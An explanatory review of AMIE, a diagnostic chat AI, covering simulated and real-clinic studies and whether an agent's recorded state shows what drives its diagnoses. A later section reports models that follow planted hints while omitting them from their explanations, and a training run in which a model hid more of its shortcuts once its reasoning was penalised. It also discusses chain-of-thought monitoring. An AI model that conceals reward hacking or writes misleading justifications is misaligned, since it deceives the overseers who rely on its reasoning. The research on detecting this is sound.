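Both AMIE and the physicians were more accurate with documents than with skin photographs or heart tracings. AMIE's lead in accuracy was statistically significant only for documents, the easiest type to read. Splitting the scenarios by type makes a real difference harder to detect, so AMIE may also be more accurate with the other two. Specialists rated AMIE's differential diagnoses and plans as more appropriate than the physicians' for all three types.

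Saab and colleagues also grouped the consultations by the specialists' ratings. When the specialists judged an image to be poor, top-3 accuracy fell for both AMIE and the physicians, but significantly less for AMIE. Accuracy showed a similar pattern when there were hallucinated findings, as described earlier. When the specialists judged that AMIE or the physician had used the artifact properly in reasoning, accuracy was higher, by about the same amount for both. Saab and colleagues take this as evidence that the scenarios tested the use of images as well as questioning.

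These divisions are weaker evidence than the main comparison because the groups were set by the specialists' opinions, not by chance. The specialists also knew the correct diagnosis, so they may have been more inclined to judge that a physician used the photograph well if the physician got the answer right. Ratings of image quality are less prone to this bias, though a poor photograph may happen to belong to a harder case. A better test would randomly assign clean and degraded copies of the same artifact.

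### Doubts about the comparison

Saab and colleagues acknowledge that text chat may have made the physicians perform worse, as it may have in the 2024 test. Text chat probably explains only part of AMIE's lead, because a later version of AMIE also diagnosed more accurately than physicians who could speak to the actor on a video call.

The blinding may have failed in some consultations, because AMIE and physicians write differently. An actor or specialist who guessed which was which could have let that guess affect their ratings. This matters more for measures such as empathy than for diagnostic accuracy, which depends on whether a named disease is on the list.

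The case histories are another weakness. In the skin and heart scenarios, the artifact came from a real person, but the exam organisations and specialists wrote much of the history afterwards to fit it. These histories, like the invented ones in the simulated heart cases, may fit a language model's learned patterns better than a real patient's account would.

The specialists' ratings also depend on the form that AMIE filled in after the conversation. AMIE could search the web while writing the form's management plan, so the ratings of its plans include the benefit of the search. The form's differential diagnosis may not match the one AMIE gave the patient in the chat.

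Another problem is that the statistical analysis allows for some scenarios being harder than others, but not for some physicians being better than others. Nineteen physicians conducted the 105 consultations, five or six each on average, so a few weak physicians could have lowered the group's results. The result is therefore less certain to hold for physicians in general than the significance tests suggest.

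Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and all the authors are or were its employees. They also designed the measures for artifacts. This makes independent replication more valuable, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong. Other groups can use Gemini 2.0 Flash and the published description of the framework, but they would have to write their own code and prompts because Google has not released them.

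### The clinic study and its 98 patients

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice with about 40,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026.

The study was open to adults with a single complaint if the clinic's triage staff had decided they did not need emergency care. They also had to be existing patients of the practice, have English as their main language, and own a laptop or desktop computer. The team excluded patients who were pregnant or had a mental health complaint.

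| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Agreed by phone to take part | 140 |
| Signed the consent form and started the chat | 114 |
| Completed the chat | 100 |
| Also attended the appointment | 98 |

The preprint's abstract gives the number of patients as 100, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), a report on the *Lancet* version, gives 98. The figures are consistent because 100 patients completed the chat, but the analysis left out two who missed their appointments and so had no clinician's assessment to compare with AMIE's. One could not have a scheduled video visit because state law did not allow it while the patient was outside Massachusetts, and the other had recovered. Both later saw their doctor, and missing the appointment did them no harm.

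Of the 14 patients who started the chat but did not complete it, seven had technical problems or departed from the study's procedure, and system failures stopped another five. The other two wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related or mental health concern, but the clinic had recorded a different reason for their visit. An agent that copied the recorded reason into its patient profile would have started with the wrong complaint.

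The participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients, probably in part because taking part required a computer. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but about half of the participants were under 50. Supervising physicians reported that older patients often took longer because they typed slowly and had longer lists of medicines and illnesses. The study therefore has less evidence about the patients whose histories are hardest to record.

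### Live supervision and the corrections

One of seven physicians watched each chat through a video call on which the patient shared their screen. The physicians kept their cameras and microphones off. They had to stop the chat if the patient might harm themselves or someone else, if the AI caused serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

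No chat met any of these conditions. This is encouraging, but 100 chats are too few to rule out a rare danger. If 3% of chats called for a stop, a run of 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty:

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

AMIE still made mistakes, although no supervisor stopped a chat. According to the preprint, supervisors spoke up three times. One asked about further symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. A third corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. Live Well News reports that in the *Lancet* version, supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement.

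The case in which the supervisor asked about further symptoms is the most relevant to how an agent chooses questions, because a physician thought AMIE had left out something needed to rule out an emergency. The omission did no harm, but it is the same kind of gap as not asking the patient with chest pain about effort. The wrong date may have a simpler cause. AMIE's model was trained on text up to January 2025, and without today's date in its input, a model can easily treat a later date as being in the future. If that was the cause, the developers could fix it by including the date in the prompt.

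The study could not test how AMIE handles a real emergency, because triage staff had already removed patients who needed emergency care and none of the participants went on to need it. Our patient with chest pain would have talked to AMIE only if the clinic's staff had missed the danger. AMIE's questions would then have mattered a great deal, but the study included no such case.

### How often AMIE had the right diagnosis

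Eight weeks after each appointment, three internists read the patient's records, including later tests and specialists' notes, and decided on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. Two of them then compared the final diagnosis with AMIE's differential. They counted an AMIE diagnosis as correct if it matched exactly or was very close.

| Place of the final diagnosis on AMIE's list | Patients |
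|---|---|
| First | 55 |
| Second or third | 18 |
| Fourth to seventh | 15 |
| Not on the list | 10 |

AMIE listed the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, ranked it in the top three for 75%, and ranked it first for 56%. With 98 patients, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way for the 90% figure and ten for the 56% figure.

The 90% figure is the right one for judging AMIE as a tool that reminds clinicians of possible diagnoses. It would overstate how well AMIE could diagnose alone, because someone else would still have to do most of the narrowing down from a list of seven diseases. AMIE's leading diagnosis was wrong for 43 patients.

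The leading diagnosis was correct far less often than in the video study with actors, where AMIE reached 91%. The two studies used different versions of AMIE and different cases, so the gap does not measure the effect of real patients alone. Some of the gap is to be expected, because an actor's scenario has one correct answer and is written so that the consultation can reveal it. A real patient may need an examination or a blood test before anyone can make the diagnosis.

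The final diagnoses are also uncertain. Tests confirmed the diagnosis for 46 patients. The other 52 had no confirming test, often because the complaint went away, and in many of these cases the final diagnosis was what the clinician had thought at the appointment. Clinicians received AMIE's list of diagnoses before that appointment. If the list influenced their opinions, AMIE was being scored against diagnoses it had helped shape. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower for the patients with a confirming test, but it was still high and the difference was not significant, so this influence probably doesn't account for most of AMIE's success.

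The results also combine two models. After 50 chats, replies had become too slow, so Brodeur and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected this to reduce performance only minimally.

### AMIE's plans and the clinicians'

Eight internists compared AMIE's differentials and management plans with the clinicians', with three internists assessing each case. To hide who wrote each one, the team cut both differentials to the same length and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite both plans in a standard format. The table shows the raters' preferences.

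| | Clinician's better | Equal | AMIE's better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 18 | 67 | 13 |
| Management plan | 26 | 47 | 25 |

When the internists rated each plan separately, they found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but they rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and cost-effective. Yesil (2026), a physician commenting on the study in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, concludes that human doctors still write better treatment plans. That is true of cost and practicality but too strong overall, because the internists preferred AMIE's plan almost as often as the clinician's.

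A plausible reason AMIE's plans cost more is that it could not examine the patient or read the medical record. It therefore had to consider more diseases, and a plan that covers more diseases includes more tests. A clinician who has pressed on a sore chest can rule out several possibilities without ordering a test. Brodeur and colleagues expect AMIE's plans to improve once it has access to records and images. They also conclude that it needs further work on cost and practicality, which differ from one clinic to another.

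The clinicians had another advantage, which makes the tie in overall quality hard to interpret. They received AMIE's transcript and summary before the appointment, so their plans may contain some of AMIE's work. The study therefore compared AMIE alone with clinicians who had AMIE's output, an examination and the patient's record. Coming close under these conditions is a good result for AMIE, but the study can't show how clinicians would have done without AMIE, or whether reading its output made their plans better or worse.

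The attempt to hide the source was only partly successful. Raters made a guess in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were correct (59% of all cases), compared with the 50% expected by chance. This could have biased the ratings in either direction, depending on what the raters thought of AI.

The 105-scenario study and the clinic study suggest that AMIE's advantage over physicians depends on the setting. In text chat with actors, where both had the same information, AMIE's differentials were better. In the clinic, where the physicians worked in their usual way and had more information, raters found the differentials about equally good. With 98 patients, the clinic study could have missed a small difference, but it would probably have shown a large advantage for AMIE.

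### What patients and clinicians reported

Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the chat and were still more favourable after the appointment. Most rated the conversation well and would use AMIE again. But fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy.

The patient actors in the earlier study rated AMIE above physicians for honesty and trustworthiness. An actor pretending to be ill has no private information to protect, so an OSCE may be a poor test of trust. Trust also affects the diagnosis, because a patient who doubts that a chat is confidential may leave out a sexually transmitted infection or how much they drink. The agent's record would then be wrong even if the agent kept it carefully.

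The physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE's empathy and its handling of concerns more highly than the patients did. Ratings by outside readers, which many studies of conversational AI rely on, may therefore be too high.

Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. Before 16 of these visits, they had not had a chance to read AMIE's output. In the other 44, they found it helpful 33 times and somewhat unhelpful four times. They thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of the visits. In interviews, clinicians compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student and said they could spend more of the visit checking facts and less collecting them. Some found it inefficient that the notes came at a different time from their usual preparation, because they had to review the same patient twice.

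Google has presented these findings favourably. It announced the *Lancet* publication in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Clinicians did report in interviews that they built rapport more quickly, but all the patients in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) suggests that such systems could give physicians back time with their patients. That may be right, but the study cannot establish it without a comparison group. Any time saved would also have to be weighed against the time a physician spent watching each chat.

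Participants had chosen to take part, received $25 or $50, and knew that a physician was watching. This could have made them more cooperative and more positive than ordinary patients. Alphabet funded this study too, although many of its authors work at the hospital. One of its senior authors was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study period.

### What the results say about the internal state

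Most of these results concern AMIE as a whole. AMIE and physicians differ in medical knowledge, speed, writing style and patience as well as in how they track a case, so a better score for AMIE does not show that its patient profile or list of gaps helped. Only the study with simulated patients directly compared AMIE with and without the framework.

The 105 scenarios come closest to testing AMIE's internal state when AMIE has to ask for an artifact, because its gap list is supposed to prompt the request. But any capable model will probably ask for a picture when a patient mentions a rash, even without a gap list. The scenarios would test the list better if the need for an artifact became clear only after several answers from the patient.

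The clinic study tested whether AMIE collected the history, but not whether it requested artifacts, because the chat was text only. The internists who rated the conversations found the family history inadequate for four patients, the past medical history for two and the medicines for one. For another 43 patients, they judged that AMIE could acceptably leave out the family history. AMIE therefore seldom missed a standard part of the history. Its list of gaps may have helped, but the study did not include a version without the list, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

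These ratings also cover broad topics, so they may not reflect the omission of a single important question, such as the one the supervisor asked about a possible emergency.

Across the two studies, only the turn-by-turn analysis described earlier examined the internal state directly. In that analysis, AMIE's confidence rose whether or not its leading diagnosis was right, a weakness that the overall scores would not have revealed.

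### Other trials with patients

Real patients have also used conversational systems other than AMIE, including Mo, a medical advice chatbot from the French company Alan. Brodeur and colleagues write that a physician rates each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. According to Saab and colleagues, patients who used Mo reported greater satisfaction and clearer information. This supervision takes less of a physician's time than watching a whole chat, but the patient may read a wrong reply before the physician does.

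In another study, patients talked to a language model before seeing a specialist. This made the consultations more efficient, and patients felt their care was better coordinated. A third system used older machine learning methods and hand-written rules to give diagnoses and plans for patients at a virtual urgent care service. Researchers later compared these with the physicians' decisions. Brodeur and colleagues consider their study the first in which an AI based on a language model conducted a text-based urgent care visit under live supervision.

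Google's other recent results come from simulations. In June 2026, *Nature* published a study of an AMIE version that manages a disease over several visits. Nature Asia (2026) reports that this version reasoned about management as well as physicians did, chose more precise treatments and tests, and followed clinical guidelines more closely. In the clinic study, clinicians had the more practical and cheaper plans, but the two studies measured different things. A plan can follow the guidelines exactly and still include a scan that the clinic can't arrange this week, or that an examination would have made unnecessary. According to the *Nature* study, AMIE needs more work before clinical use. Google's video version has also been tested only in simulated consultations (Palepu, 2026: *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*).

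A larger trial would need to randomly assign patients to see a clinician with or without a prior AMIE chat. It could then compare missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and the length of visits. Google has announced a nationwide study of virtual care, which could provide that comparison if it includes a control group without the chat. The trial would also need a third group of patients who talk to the same model without the state-aware framework, to test whether the internal state itself helps.

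## Whether the recorded state shows what drives the diagnosis

A clinician reviewing the conversation with the chest-pain patient might see that, at one turn, the agent's gap list starts with whether effort brings on the pain, and that its next message asks about stairs. The gap seems to have prompted the question, but the agent might have asked it even with an empty list, because doctors ask it of nearly everyone with chest pain and it therefore appears many times in the model's training text.

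A written record or explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the system's output. An accurate record can be unfaithful, because every entry in the profile could be true of the patient while the diagnosis came from something else, such as his age and the word "burning". Testing faithfulness takes an experiment, since comparing the record with the transcript only shows whether it is accurate.

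### Four kinds of evidence

An inspector could examine the stored state, the reasoning many models write before they answer, an explanation the model gives afterwards, or the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Stored state | Wrong, missing or outdated facts, and what the program passed to the next step | Whether the next step used them |
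| Written reasoning | Doubts, alternatives and intermediate conclusions | Influences that the model does not mention |
| Explanation afterwards | Whether the evidence can justify the diagnosis | How the model reached it |
| Activations | Information that the model has not written down | Whether that information affects the output |

Some entries that look like part of the state are explanations written after the decision. In *DIPSY*, the agent returns each question with an "intent", a note of the information it seeks. The required format puts the question first, and a language model writes its output in order, so it has fixed the question before it writes the intent.

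The probabilities in EviDx may not show what drives its diagnosis either. When the agent tries to finish, it sends its diagnosis and probabilities in a single message. The example that Zeng and colleagues put in its instructions gives the diagnosis first, then probabilities of 0.95 for a heart attack and 0.05 for everything else, with a comment that uncertainty is low. The entropy of those probabilities is 0.29 bits, well below the observer's limit. A model that has just written its diagnosis may choose probabilities to suit it, or copy the example. This doesn't always happen, since in the Meckel's diverticulum case the model's first attempt reported too much uncertainty to pass.

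### Why the state might deserve more trust

The stored state may influence the diagnosis because later steps take it as input. The program lists the missing information before asking a question and puts that list in the prompt for the next step, so the list can influence the question, unlike an explanation written afterward. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes a version of AMIE with two agents, one that talks to the patient and one that plans treatment. Both agents read the same summary, differential diagnosis and plan, so an error in any of these could affect both the conversation and the treatment.

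However, the model can also bypass the recorded state. In the design Saab and colleagues describe, AMIE's decision module and management plan both draw on the dialogue history as well as the stored state. *MeDxAgent* tells its question-writing agent to use a report on missing evidence as its "primary guide", but the same prompt contains the conversation so far or a summary of it. A capable model could therefore choose its question from the conversation alone.

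A conclusion the model has already reached may also shape the record. Suppose the words "burning" and "antacids" are enough to make the model favour reflux. It then lists two gaps, whether the pain follows meals and whether it gets worse lying down, and asks about both. Someone inspecting the record would see that each question follows from a listed gap, and the list may really have determined the questions. But the model chose those gaps because it already favoured reflux, while the record makes it look as if the model was still undecided.

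These two failures need different remedies. If the model bypasses the record, developers can withhold the conversation from the later step, but that step then can't use the patient's exact words to correct a wrong entry. Withholding the conversation doesn't help if the model wrote the record to fit a guess, because the guess is already in the record.

### When a program chooses the question

In MedClarify and CaRDI, a program calculates which question to ask, so anyone with the stored numbers can repeat the calculation. For the chest-pain patient, the program asked about pressing rather than effort only because the question about pressing scored higher, at 0.46 bits against 0.15. An inspector can also work out what would have changed the choice. With beliefs of 0.40 for reflux, 0.10 for a strain and 0.50 for acute coronary syndrome, effort would have scored 0.37 bits and pressing 0.21, so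 the program would have asked about effort.

This resembles MYCIN's WHY command, which showed the rule behind a question. But experts had written MYCIN's rules, and a doctor could dispute the strength they gave each one. In MedClarify, as Wong and colleagues describe it, a language model supplies both the starting beliefs and the candidate questions. If the model never proposes the question about effort, the calculation shows only why the chosen question was chosen over the other candidates.

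CaRDI's probabilities come mostly from a dataset, so an inspector can trace them to counts of patient records. Those counts may be wrong for a particular clinic, but the clinic can compare them with its own. BALAR uses its calculation to choose questions, but not to make the final diagnosis.

### Editing the state to see what changes

When a language model makes the choice, developers can test whether the recorded state affects it. They save a consultation at one turn, edit the state, and let the agent continue from there.

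| Edit to the saved state | What should change if the state drives the next step |
|---|---|
| Delete "whether effort brings on the pain" from the gaps | The agent asks about effort less often |
| Swap reflux and acute coronary syndrome in the differential | Questions about meals give way to questions about effort and breathlessness |
| Delete the "visually confirmed" line of spots from the rash patient's state | Scabies loses support, or the agent asks for another photograph |

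A model's output varies from run to run, so the test needs many replays of each version of the list, including one with a harmless edit for comparison, such as a reworded gap. In an invented example, the agent asks about effort in 80 of 100 replays with the original list, 78 with the gap reworded and 75 with the gap deleted. The gap then has little influence on whether the agent asks about effort.

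Deleting part of a model's record may leave its diagnosis unchanged because the same information exists elsewhere. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) illustrates this with agents that do office work and programming. Deleting an agent's stored reasoning partway through an office task lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.81, and the agent wrote about four times as much new reasoning. Clearing the reasoning after the agent had saved its code to disk left the score unchanged. In a consultation, the model can still get the deleted information from the conversation, so developers should repeat the test with the conversation hidden. If editing the record changes the diagnosis only when the conversation is hidden, the model can use the record but normally relies on the conversation.

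Replacing an entry with a false one makes the recorded state conflict with the conversation, which is more informative but harder to judge. If the edited state lists pain on effort as denied, but the patient has written that climbing stairs brings it on, the agent ought to go by what the patient wrote. An agent that ignores the false entry is safer for the patient, but its record is a poorer guide to what it will do. A good agent would point out the conflict and ask the patient again, which would protect the patient and keep the record useful as a guide to the agent's behaviour.

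Nobody appears to have published such a test on a conversational diagnostic agent. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (October 2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical reasoning. It found one partial solution, for multiple-choice questions only, and recommends extending that design to free-text differentials.

Two other systems edit the patient's evidence and leave the agent's record unchanged. *CDEG* (2026) checks whether changing the evidence reverses a model's preference between two diagnoses. It runs each comparison twice, with the diagnoses in opposite orders, and discards cases where the order affects the result. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) removes or changes a group of findings and measures how much the probability of the original diagnosis changes.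 Both methods test whether the diagnosis depends on the evidence, so a model that ignored its own record could still do well on them.

### Edited checklists outside medicine

The closest test of this kind comes from subjects other than diagnosis. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write a structured intermediate record and then a final answer. In one task, the model marked a student's chemistry answer by filling in six to eight true-or-false entries, each worth a set number of points, and then gave the total. The team then flipped an entry and asked for the total again. Each edit had exactly one correct total, because the entries determine it.

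The table shows how often two of the largest models gave an answer that matched their own record, and how often the answer matched both before and after the edit.

| Task | Qwen3-235B: before → before and after | Llama 3.1 70B: before → before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers | 83% → 70% | 70% → 64% |
| Checking claims with yes-or-no sub-questions | 45% → 10% | 81% → 59% |
| Checking statements against a table | 66% → 56% | 47% → 35% |
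| Predicting what a short program outputs | 74% → 16% | 60% → 43% |

Across all 12 models, the average drop was around 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks, and smaller on the statements about tables. The Qwen model's drop on the last task is the most worrying for medicine. A strong model can work out a program's output from the code, so it does not need the step-by-step trace it has just written. In the chemistry task, the total depends on the point values, and the larger models followed the edited entries more often. A diagnostic agent with the whole conversation in its prompt is closer to the program task, because it can reach a diagnosis without its profile.

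Edits that introduced an error generally changed the answer more reliably than edits that corrected one. This is a problem for a clinician who corrects a mistaken entry and expects the diagnosis to change accordingly.

Firmer instructions did not reliably help. When the prompt told Qwen3-8B to treat the record as the ultimate truth, the share of cases that matched before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63% in chemistry but fell from 31% to 21% in claim checking. MeDxAgent's instruction to use its report as the primary guide may therefore have little effect.

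Training on examples of followed edits worked better on chemistry, where the share reached 73%, but left claim checking at 29%.

Having a program compute the answer from the record nearly closed the gap. In most combinations of model and task, the drop after an edit was then less than three percentage points. The model only had to copy the edited record into its request to the program, which is much easier than reasoning from it. This supports leaving the calculation to a program, as MedClarify does, but most clinical judgments have no agreed formula that a program could compute. Somov and colleagues also tested only models that anyone can download, and they switched off the Qwen models' long reasoning.

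### A correct record and a wrong action

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested two small models that could reason before acting. The agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone, while background events changed the locks without stating their new state. The history in the prompt always gave the agent enough information to work out which files were locked.

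Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B targeted a locked file in 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file. Placing an accurate table of every lock just before the command lowered this only to 32%, so a correct record in the prompt was not enough to ensure a correct action. When the model wrote its own reasoning first, the figure was 6%.

The reasoning also affected what the agent did. Mouseli and Moayedi took pairs of histories that differed in one lock and gave the agent the reasoning it had written for the other history. Qwen3-8B then moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, but in none when it used its own reasoning. A diagnostic agent's reasoning just before a question may likewise be a better guide to that question than the stored profile.

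Outdated notes could lead a model to act wrongly. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked and a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases with its notes in the prompt, and in 10 without them. AMIE's state had a similar outdated entry when it listed thyroid tests as missing after the patient had sent them. The file tests used 8- and 9-billion-parameter models in a toy file system, so the rates are weak evidence about AMIE, but they show that an agent can follow an old note over newer evidence.

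### Tests of medical reasoning

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), the multiple-choice study that the October review mentions, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. The models answered 86% to 92% correctly and explained each answer in up to five steps, each quoting the words it relied on from the question. The team then blanked out the material that each step relied on, one step at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

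Afolabi and colleagues read this as a sign that many explanations were justifications after the fact. The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a well-supported diagnosis should stay the same when one finding is removed. If a patient has pain on effort, sweating and an abnormal heart tracing, a doctor who relied on all three would still suspect a heart problem without any one of them. Blanking out part of the question also tests only whether the answer depends on the cited fact, not whether it depends on the written step.

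They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. But ChatGPT-5's correction rate is based on only the eight questions it initially got wrong. Overall, the removals slightly lowered average accuracy for all three models.

Their test with hints gives clearer evidence. The team added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, and accuracy dropped by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other two models' almost never did. The explanations that left out the hint gave medical reasons for an answer that came from it.

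A consultation can contain hints too, such as a patient's remark that a relative who is a doctor suspects reflux. The agent might record relief from antacids as its evidence and leave out the remark. Such a remark is a much weaker cue than a statement of the correct answer, so the effect in a clinic may be smaller.

Afolabi and colleagues describe two related studies from 2025. MedOmni-45° tested medical models under seven kinds of hint and found that none performed well while also resisting the hints and being open about them. In the second, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct exam answer with "None of the other answers", and every model's accuracy fell substantially. This suggests that the models relied partly on matching familiar patterns, though it does not directly test their explanations.

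Written reasoning can omit a hint that influenced the answer and still help produce that answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measured how much of a hint's effect on the answer passed through the written reasoning. In several settings, including both datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, the reasoning affected the answer even when it never mentioned the hint.

### Reading the activations

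A model's activations might reveal a conclusion that it has not written down. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from the activations. A developer could train one on finished consultations to predict the leading diagnosis, then run it at every turn. If the probe indicated reflux from the second message while the stored differential still treated the diagnosis as open, the developer would have reason to suspect that the record was following an early guess. The developer could also train a probe for uncertainty and compare its output with the model's stated confidence.

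Experiments outside medicine show how such a reading can mislead. In the file-system study, probes on Qwen3-8B recovered the locks with 0.79 accuracy, but a classifier that used only the words in the prompt reached 0.77. Guessing would score 0.5. A probe for reflux might likewise respond to the word "burning" and reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. The probes also became much less reliable after a lock changed, when an inspector would most need them.

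A model may report a fact correctly without using it to choose an action. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file that the history listed as locked and that no later event had changed. When asked directly about such files, the model nearly always identified the lock correctly. Mouseli and Moayedi then copied activations from one version of a history into another to see which ones affected the output. The model's answer about the lock depended on different parts of the prompt than its command did. By analogy, a diagnostic agent might name acute coronary syndrome when asked what else is possible, without considering it when choosing its next question.

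Okcu, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in agents that move around simple grids (*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, 2026). The models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. Their reported uncertainty fell as they settled on an action, but individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in which action they favoured. A diagnostic agent's reported uncertainty could therefore fall as it commits to a diagnosis without that fall being the reason it commits.

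### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

Developers might reward a model for writing better records, but an accident at Google shows a danger in this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning.

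The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those signs, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

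An inspector who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. The same could happen with clinical records. If developers mark down records that contain doubts, contradictions or a sudden change of diagnosis, the model can score better by reasoning more carefully or by leaving the doubts out. A record of the chest-pain patient that moved smoothly towards a diagnosis of reflux would score well even if the model had never properly considered a heart problem.

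ProMed rewards the model when its summary contains facts from the patient's case, so neat wording alone isn't enough. Rewarding records that a clinician or language model finds convincing doesn't prevent the model from being rewarded for wording alone. Developers can train the record to agree with the transcript and leave the model's reasoning out of the reward, as Google now does.

Google's evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and a clinical record differs from a model's working notes. The effect may also depend on how strong the training pressure is. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that light training against a monitor of the reasoning produced more capable and better-behaved agents. However, the video version of AMIE uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Cheng reports has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model,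 as measured by a test created after Google released the model.

### What an imperfect record can still expose

A reader can find many errors in a record by comparing it with the conversation, whether or not the record shows what drove the diagnosis. In AMIE's state, these include the outdated entry for thyroid tests and the request for rash pictures that AMIE closed too early. If the chest-pain patient's profile says he denied pain on effort, but he wrote that climbing stairs brings it on, the clinician should ask him again, even if the model ignored the entry.

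The same reasoning supports reading what models write before they act. In the OpenAI paper, a monitor that read o3-mini's reasoning on programming tasks caught far more cheating than one that saw only its actions and outputs. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of oversight imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends using it alongside other safety methods.

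A doubt or contradiction in the record is a good reason to look closer, but finding none is only weak reassurance, and even weaker if training rewarded the model for keeping the record tidy.

Developers can also compare the gap list with the agent's next question across many consultations, without editing anything. If the agent keeps asking about meals while effort is at the top of its list, something other than the list is determining its questions. Agreement between the two would be weaker evidence that the list determines the questions, because a model that had already settled on reflux could write a list to match.

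## Who can examine the record, and what the rules require

Hardly anyone outside AMIE's research team can compare the gap list with the agent's questions, because that requires access to both. In the Boston clinic study, the system logged its internal state at every turn, but Brodeur and colleagues published only averages from that log, such as the mean probability of the leading diagnosis at each turn. Outside readers therefore can't check the state behind any one patient's diagnosis.

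### What each party could see in the clinic study

| Party | What they could examine |
|---|---|
| Patient | The chat, including AMIE's recap of the history and its possible diagnoses |
| Clinician | The transcript, a summary and the possible diagnoses |
| Hospital | The transcripts, the surveys and the patient's medical record |
| Google | Transcripts without identifying details, the logged state, and its own code and prompts |
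| Outside researchers | The published study |

Neither patients nor their clinicians saw AMIE's management plan, which the team kept for research. When a resident (a doctor in training) saw the patient, the resident received the documents but the supervising senior physician did not.

The team also withheld AMIE's written reasoning from clinicians, mainly because it was too long to read before an appointment. Brodeur and colleagues add that showing it would probably not improve diagnosis, since AMIE's confidence rose whether or not it was right. That is a good reason to withhold the confidence figures but a weaker reason to withhold the gap list, because a clinician who reads that nobody has asked about effort can ask the patient.

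Google has not released the code or prompts for this version because, according to the study, the system depends on internal tools and unmonitored medical use could be unsafe. Neither reason rules out confidential access for someone investigating an injury. A hospital could require such access in its contract with the developer.

### What a log should hold for each turn

An audit log lets someone reconstruct what a system did. For a diagnostic agent, a useful log would store the following at every turn.

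| Entry | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, prompt version and settings | An error may affect only one version |
| The patient's exact message | To compare the profile with the patient's words |
| The original photograph, tracing or document, and the model's description of it | To tell a misreading from a poor image |
| The state before and after the turn | To find when a wrong entry appeared |
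| The question sent | To compare it with the gaps listed at the time |
| The questions rejected, with any scores | To see whether the agent considered asking something else |
| The result of each check on whether to stop, and the gaps still open | To see what the agent left unasked |

The program around the model should write the log, and it should add corrections as new entries while keeping the old ones. It should also store probabilities as numbers in fixed fields. Otherwise someone has to extract them with a second language model, as the clinic team did, which can introduce errors.

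Rejected questions are easy to log in MedClarify or CaRDI, where a program scores several candidates. In AMIE's published design, the model writes its next question without scoring alternatives, so there may be no rejected questions to log. Asking the model afterwards what else it considered, or why it stopped, would only produce an explanation written after the decision. The log should hold the decision module's input and output, and record any written justification separately.

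### Investigating a missed heart emergency

Suppose the patient with chest pain describes burning and mentions his antacids. The agent asks about meals and lying down, gives reflux as its leading diagnosis, and suggests a routine appointment. He has a heart attack the next day. The transcript shows that the agent never asked about exertion, but the omission could have several causes.

| What the log shows | What went wrong | A possible remedy |
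|---|---|---|
| Effort never appeared among the gaps | The model did not think of it | Require the question for every patient with chest pain |
| Effort was the top gap when questioning ended | The stopping check was too lax | Block stopping while a gap about a dangerous disease is open |
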